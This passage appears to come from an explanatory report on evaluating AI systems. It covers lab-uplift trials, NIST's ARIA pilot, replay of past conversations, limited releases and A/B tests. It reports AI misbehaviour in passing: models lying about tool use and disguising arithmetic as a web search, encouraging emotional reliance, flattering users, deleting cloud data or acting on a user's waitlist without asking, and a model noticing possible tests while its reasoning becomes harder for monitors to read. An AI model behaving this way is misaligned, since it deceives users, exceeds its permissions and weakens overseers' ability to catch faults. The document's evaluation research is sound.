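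The result surprised people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
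| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain. But much of the virologists' error was in predicting how well people would do without AI, and no test of a model could have corrected that. A trial's control group is useful partly because it measures what people can already do.

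### Why the biology trials disagree

Other studies found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices worked on difficult biology questions and computer-based problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

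The study behind the 4.16 figure and the Active Site trial differ more in what the researchers scored than in the models they used. Both used models from around mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the gap between the results. Someone can copy a model's answer to a question, but completing a laboratory task requires noticing when something has gone wrong and doing many steps by hand. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see how to do things.

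The study with the 4.16 figure was also only partly randomized. Ten of its participants alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47, who had technical backgrounds, were randomly assigned. Some had experience writing prompts or testing language models. These differences could have affected the size of the gain, though they probably don't account for most of a fourfold increase.

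Lack of practical skill was only part of the Active Site participants' problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, including on planning that needed no laboratory work, and had responded badly to poorly written prompts. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

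The reanalysis is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters who had seen the 2025 result predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. The reanalysis suggests that this forecast may be too low, but it is hard to say by how much, because novices would still have to recognize the better advice and carry it out.

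### NIST's ARIA pilot

A trial with a control group measures how much a system helps. Recruited people can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried this in a program called *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organizations submitted seven applications to the program's pilot, which is described in a paper of the same name (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

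*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains why the pilot used three harmless scenarios as stand-ins for more serious risks. A chatbot that discusses a television series without spoiling later episodes must withhold information, as a model must with dangerous knowledge. A meal planner has to adapt to different people's needs. A travel planner may confidently invent places or routes.

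NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent them a fixed set of prompts. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field tests, people used them for ordinary purposes, such as planning a trip or a meal, and stopped when they felt they had what they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire about, among other things, whether they trusted the application and were likely to take the trip or cook the meal. Experts labelled 508 conversations from the three kinds of test.

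NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Adversarial test | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner and television guide looked riskier with ordinary users than with the fixed prompts, and the meal planner looked much safer. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the field score includes users' opinions and some extra expert questions. Averaging only the five expert questions that both kinds of test share gives field scores of about 2.1 for the travel planner, 2.9 for the television guide and 2.8 for the meal planner. This removes most of the television guide's gap, but the other two remain. The meal planner's fixed prompts included a request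 for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which may be harder to handle safely than what most people ask for.

The questionnaires measured field testers' opinions of the television guide, which the experts' labels could not. Testers strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, but gave it only middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. A test that checks only for leaks would pass an application that avoids them by being vague.

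The pilot was deliberately small, so its numbers illustrate the method more than they measure the applications. The field tests had no control group, so they can't show whether anyone planned a better trip than they would have with a search engine. Participants also reported what they intended to do, not what they later did. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki says human testers can help reveal effects "not known ahead of time". The article adds that ARIA is not a certification program, so an application can't pass or fail it. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of such an evaluation.

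### Tiers and centaurs

If trials are too slow to run on every version of every system, developers need a way to decide which systems to run them on. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose three tiers. Developers first use static benchmarks to screen for basic abilities, then simulated users to help improve how a system works with people. They run trials with real participants last, either on systems close to release or to establish how well people and AI work together in a new field.

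Kulveit and colleagues want these trials to measure the quality of the finished work, how smoothly the person and the AI recover from misunderstandings, and what happens to the person, such as whether they learn something and rely on the AI only when they should. They also worry about how benchmarks influence what developers build. Developers who compete to beat people at tasks may neglect abilities that make AI a good partner, such as asking a useful question. They cite earlier research in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make it less useful to a team, because people found it harder to predict.

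Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) make a related economic case for "centaur" evaluations, named after chess teams that combine a person and a computer. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the aim is an economy in which human work remains relevant. Haupt and Brynjolfsson treat the team's output as the product of several inputs, such as the person's skill and the AI's quality, and propose randomized trials that change one input at a time to measure its contribution. They also suggest hiring online workers as participants and keeping permanent public rankings.

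A ranking of teams could also create bad incentives. When AI alone does better than people with AI, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 trial with US doctors, a good team score may hide the fact that the person is making the result worse. Reporting the AI's solo score alongside the team's would reveal this. Someone might still want a person involved, to take responsibility or to maintain a skill, but they would know how much worse the results are with that person.

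The tiers are a sensible way to spend a limited budget, as long as systems that pass an early tier still go through the later ones. A static benchmark can miss problems that arise only in use, and it can also wrongly rule out a system, as ARIA's fixed prompts might have done with the meal planner. Developers of a new kind of product should therefore test it with a few people early, even if the main trial comes later.

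### Cost

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR compares this with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for another leading biology benchmark. The comparison somewhat understates how expensive trials are relative to benchmarks, because a developer can rerun a benchmark on each new model for little money. METR replies that most benchmarks don't stay useful for long, because models now beat them within months.

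Most trials don't need a laboratory. The Oxford trial paid people £2.25 each, and at that rate the 780 people needed to tell 55% from 45% would cost about £1,760, plus staff time. METR thinks the need for skilled staff is the main obstacle to more ambitious trials, since the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes another randomized trial of similar size, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

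Kulveit and colleagues suggest that developers share testing platforms and recruit people through online crowdsourcing. They cite LMArena, a public ranking that has successfully crowdsourced its judgements. But LMArena records which of two answers people prefer. These votes are easy to collect, but voters would probably have favored the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Delay and outdated models

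Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four major new models came out while the Active Site trial was running. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using them to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and fit an equation that forecasts uplift from benchmark scores:

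uplift ≈ *β*₁ × (benchmark 1) + *β*₂ × (benchmark 2) + …

Each *β* is a weight estimated from past trials. Developers would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast passed a danger level. But there have been few trials from which to estimate the weights. An equation with five benchmarks needs at least five results to set its weights, and more to test whether it works. At two trials a year with one model each, five results would take two and a half years. Testing several models in each trial would be faster, and METR says that adding a model is easy once participants are in place. Even then, the next model might still help people in a new way that none of the benchmarks measured.

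Some of the data from a trial remain useful after newer models replace the ones tested. The Active Site control group gives future researchers an estimate of what novices can do with the internet alone, and Rodriguez and colleagues used the trial's saved conversations to work out which failures newer models might avoid. Control groups may become harder to maintain, though. Active Site had to block the AI summaries in search engines, and 4 of the 76 people in its internet-only group still reported occasionally using AI. METR, in its study of software developers, also encountered people who refused to work without AI.

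### Unrepresentative participants

People who sign up for a trial differ from the people its results are meant to describe. In the Active Site trial, 81% were undergraduates, who were paid by the hour and could work only in four-hour sessions. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A determined person might practise with AI for months and find better ways to use it. However, participants who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could check this, which weakens the case that the trial understated the danger. The trial also gave people a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find or build. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effects outside them.

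For ordinary products, developers can do more about this problem by recruiting from the groups they expect to serve and reporting results for each. They can also let participants bring their own questions, as the SymptomAI study did. These choices make a trial more realistic but its success harder to score, because participants' real questions don't come with an answer key.

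## Limited release and records of real use

A product's users have real problems and reasons to care about the answers, which recruited participants often lack. Developers can learn from these users by replaying old conversations with a new model, releasing the model to a small group first, or randomly giving some users the new model and others the old one.

### Replaying past conversations

In a replay, the developer takes a conversation between a user and an old model, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write one instead. An automated grader checks the new reply for particular faults, such as made-up facts. The developer uses the share of replies with a given fault, across a large random sample, to forecast how often that fault will occur after release.

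OpenAI has tested such forecasts against what happened later. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or about 7.

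Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next, replay got the direction right 12 times out of 13. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, got it right 7 times. But a developer doesn't know in advance which changes will be large, and across all 27 changes the results were closer, with replay right 20 times and the usual test 16.

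The strictest test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts before looking at the results, although the model was already public by then. The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
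| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, replay did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the software they used for replay and the software that runs ChatGPT, which better engineering could reduce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports using replay before a release, but calls the method experimental and its biases sometimes significant.

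Replay can also reveal faults that nobody has written a test for. One example is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through replayed conversations would have caught it before release. Rarer faults are harder to catch, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

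### The missing next reply

A replay stops after one new reply because nobody knows what the user would have said next. It can show that a reply is flattering, but not that 20 such replies made someone more certain of a false belief.

The old model also shaped the conversation that the new model continues. Suppose the old model asked a patient how suddenly a headache began, and the new model would not have asked. The patient's answer is already in the replayed conversation, so the new model can use it to give good advice. Replay could therefore miss that the new model is worse at getting users to supply what they leave out, the skill that seemed to help most in the medical trials.

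In early experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several further turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. But those forecasts concern faults in single replies, so the result offers little reassurance about effects that build up over time.

### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to replay because they act on the world. An unreleased model that repeated an old task on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions, using the original record and a copy of the code from that time.

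OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 attempts by Astra and 73 by the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which was done by a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but that doesn't rule out suspicions the models didn't write down. The monitor also judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

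### Starting with a small group

In a limited release, a developer gives the system to a few users, watches for problems, fixes them and then widens access. Unlike replay, a limited release includes the user's next message and what follows from it.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. It initially restricted access to GPT-6 Astra even among its own staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got Astra before paying ChatGPT users, who were due to get it within days. Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It planned to use what it learned when releasing later models.

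A small group may never encounter a rare failure. Suppose the first users have 3,000 sessions and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service with a million sessions a day would have about 1,000 failures a day.

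Real sessions are rarely independent. If 200 people had 15 sessions each, and failures depended mainly on who was using the system, the test would be closer to 200 trials than to 3,000, and the highest plausible failure rate would be about 1.5%. The first users may also be unusually expert or well behaved. The Wall Street Journal's AI shopkeeper, for example, gave everything away only after nearly 70 journalists could message it. Slow effects also have no time to appear if a release widens within days.

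The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failure.

### Failures that users don't signal

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats without identifying details.

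Three language models first tagged each turn with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of the tags, but not the conversation, and judged whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. It counted 62,557 failures. In 79% of them, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the user reacted, and in 9% the user reacted to some problems but missed others.

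A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with 94% of Opus's judgements. However, both models read the same summaries, which they had helped to write, so they could easily make the same mistakes. The most common failure was the "walkaway", in which the user stops replying before the problem is solved. People also stop replying when they have what they need, and a transcript often can't show which happened.

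The 79% figure also depends on conversation length. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to object to the reply. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. That rate is still high, and it is a better estimate of how often users stay silent when they can react.

To check whether the problem persists, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message conversations. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most were still invisible. The drop is good evidence of progress, although Opus was now judging its own answers and those of models about as capable as itself, and may have missed more of their mistakes. The finding that most failures were still invisible means little, because no user saw the new replies.

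The failure rates are hard to reconcile. If 41.7% of all single-message conversations had failed, about 98% of the longer ones would also have had to fail to reach a total of 62,557 failures. Either the 2,000 conversations were unusual or the labels are less stable than we would expect from the 94% agreement.

Even so, there is strong reason to think that complaints and ratings undercount failures. A user has to notice a mistake and bother to mention it, and the Oxford participants could barely tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often see that something doesn't work. An AI developer who relied on complaints might conclude that a model was worse at programming than at subjects where users couldn't catch its errors.

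Ranking models by complaints can also put the worse one first. If one model makes 100 mistakes and users object to 40, while a more convincing model makes 200 and users object to 20, the second will appear twice as good.

The same problem weakens a limited release. If users show signs of trouble in only 21% of failures, and the developer looks only for those signs, then 3,000 sessions without any such signs are compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 210.

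### Comparing two models on live users

In a live comparison, or A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to the old or new model, so a school holiday or a news event affects both groups alike. If people keep the same model for weeks, the comparison can also capture effects that build up over many conversations.

A limited release can still mislead a developer who measures the wrong outcome. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for instance, looked good when judged by users' approval. A developer could instead count how often people have to ask again, or check whether they are still using a piece of code a week later. But developers never learn about many important outcomes, such as whether a user with a severe headache went to hospital in time.

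Results with live users can also differ from results in simulation. Before an August 2026 update, OpenAI tested its models in long conversations with simulated users who pushed for harmful replies (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). On self-harm, 96.7% of the previous ChatGPT model's replies were safe, compared with 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI tried the new model with live users, it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm. It released the update and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

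The simulated users may have applied pressure that real users rarely do. A live test could also miss a real increase, because such replies are so rare. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 bad replies about self-harm per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Detecting a 50% rise from that rate with 80% power would take about 2.1 million replies from each model, by the sample-size formula in the previous section. ChatGPT was handling 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so OpenAI could collect that many replies quickly, but most companies could not.

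### Privacy and consent

For its ChatGPT forecasts, OpenAI replayed conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed identifying details and excluded temporary chats and business accounts. These steps protect people's privacy, but they make the sample less like real use. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details made GPT-5.5 look more prone to inventing facts than it was.

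Privacy also makes the results hard for outsiders to check, since companies usually can't share users' conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Outsiders can replay WildChat conversations instead, but Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. In 2026, Anthropic ran outside researchers' questions on its own data after its legal and privacy teams had reviewed the plans. It used about 250,000 conversations each for Stanford, Oxford and METR.

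People who let a company study their old conversations haven't agreed to try a model that might be worse, and people in an A/B test often don't know they are in one. One defence of these tests is that companies replace their models anyway, and switching everyone at once exposes more people to a bad version while teaching the company less. This is convincing for small changes, but less so when the person harmed never agreed to anything, like the gym member whom another person's agent removed from a waitlist.

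A limited release is already a deployment for the people in it, because the system's failures have real consequences for them. If a system fails once in 1,000 sessions, a trial of 3,000 sessions will produce three failures on average. OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards for Astra even when only OpenAI employees were using it. A limited release exposes fewer people, but developers still need to look for severe dangers by other means first.

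Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows companies to test certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people before putting them on the market. A national authority has to approve the plan, and a test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Except in some law-enforcement tests, participants have to give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test that meets all the conditions does not legally count as releasing the system.

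The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so a company planning a test would need to check the current timetable. Most uses of a general chatbot fall outside the high-risk categories, and Article 60 does not require consent for an ordinary A/B test of such a chatbot.
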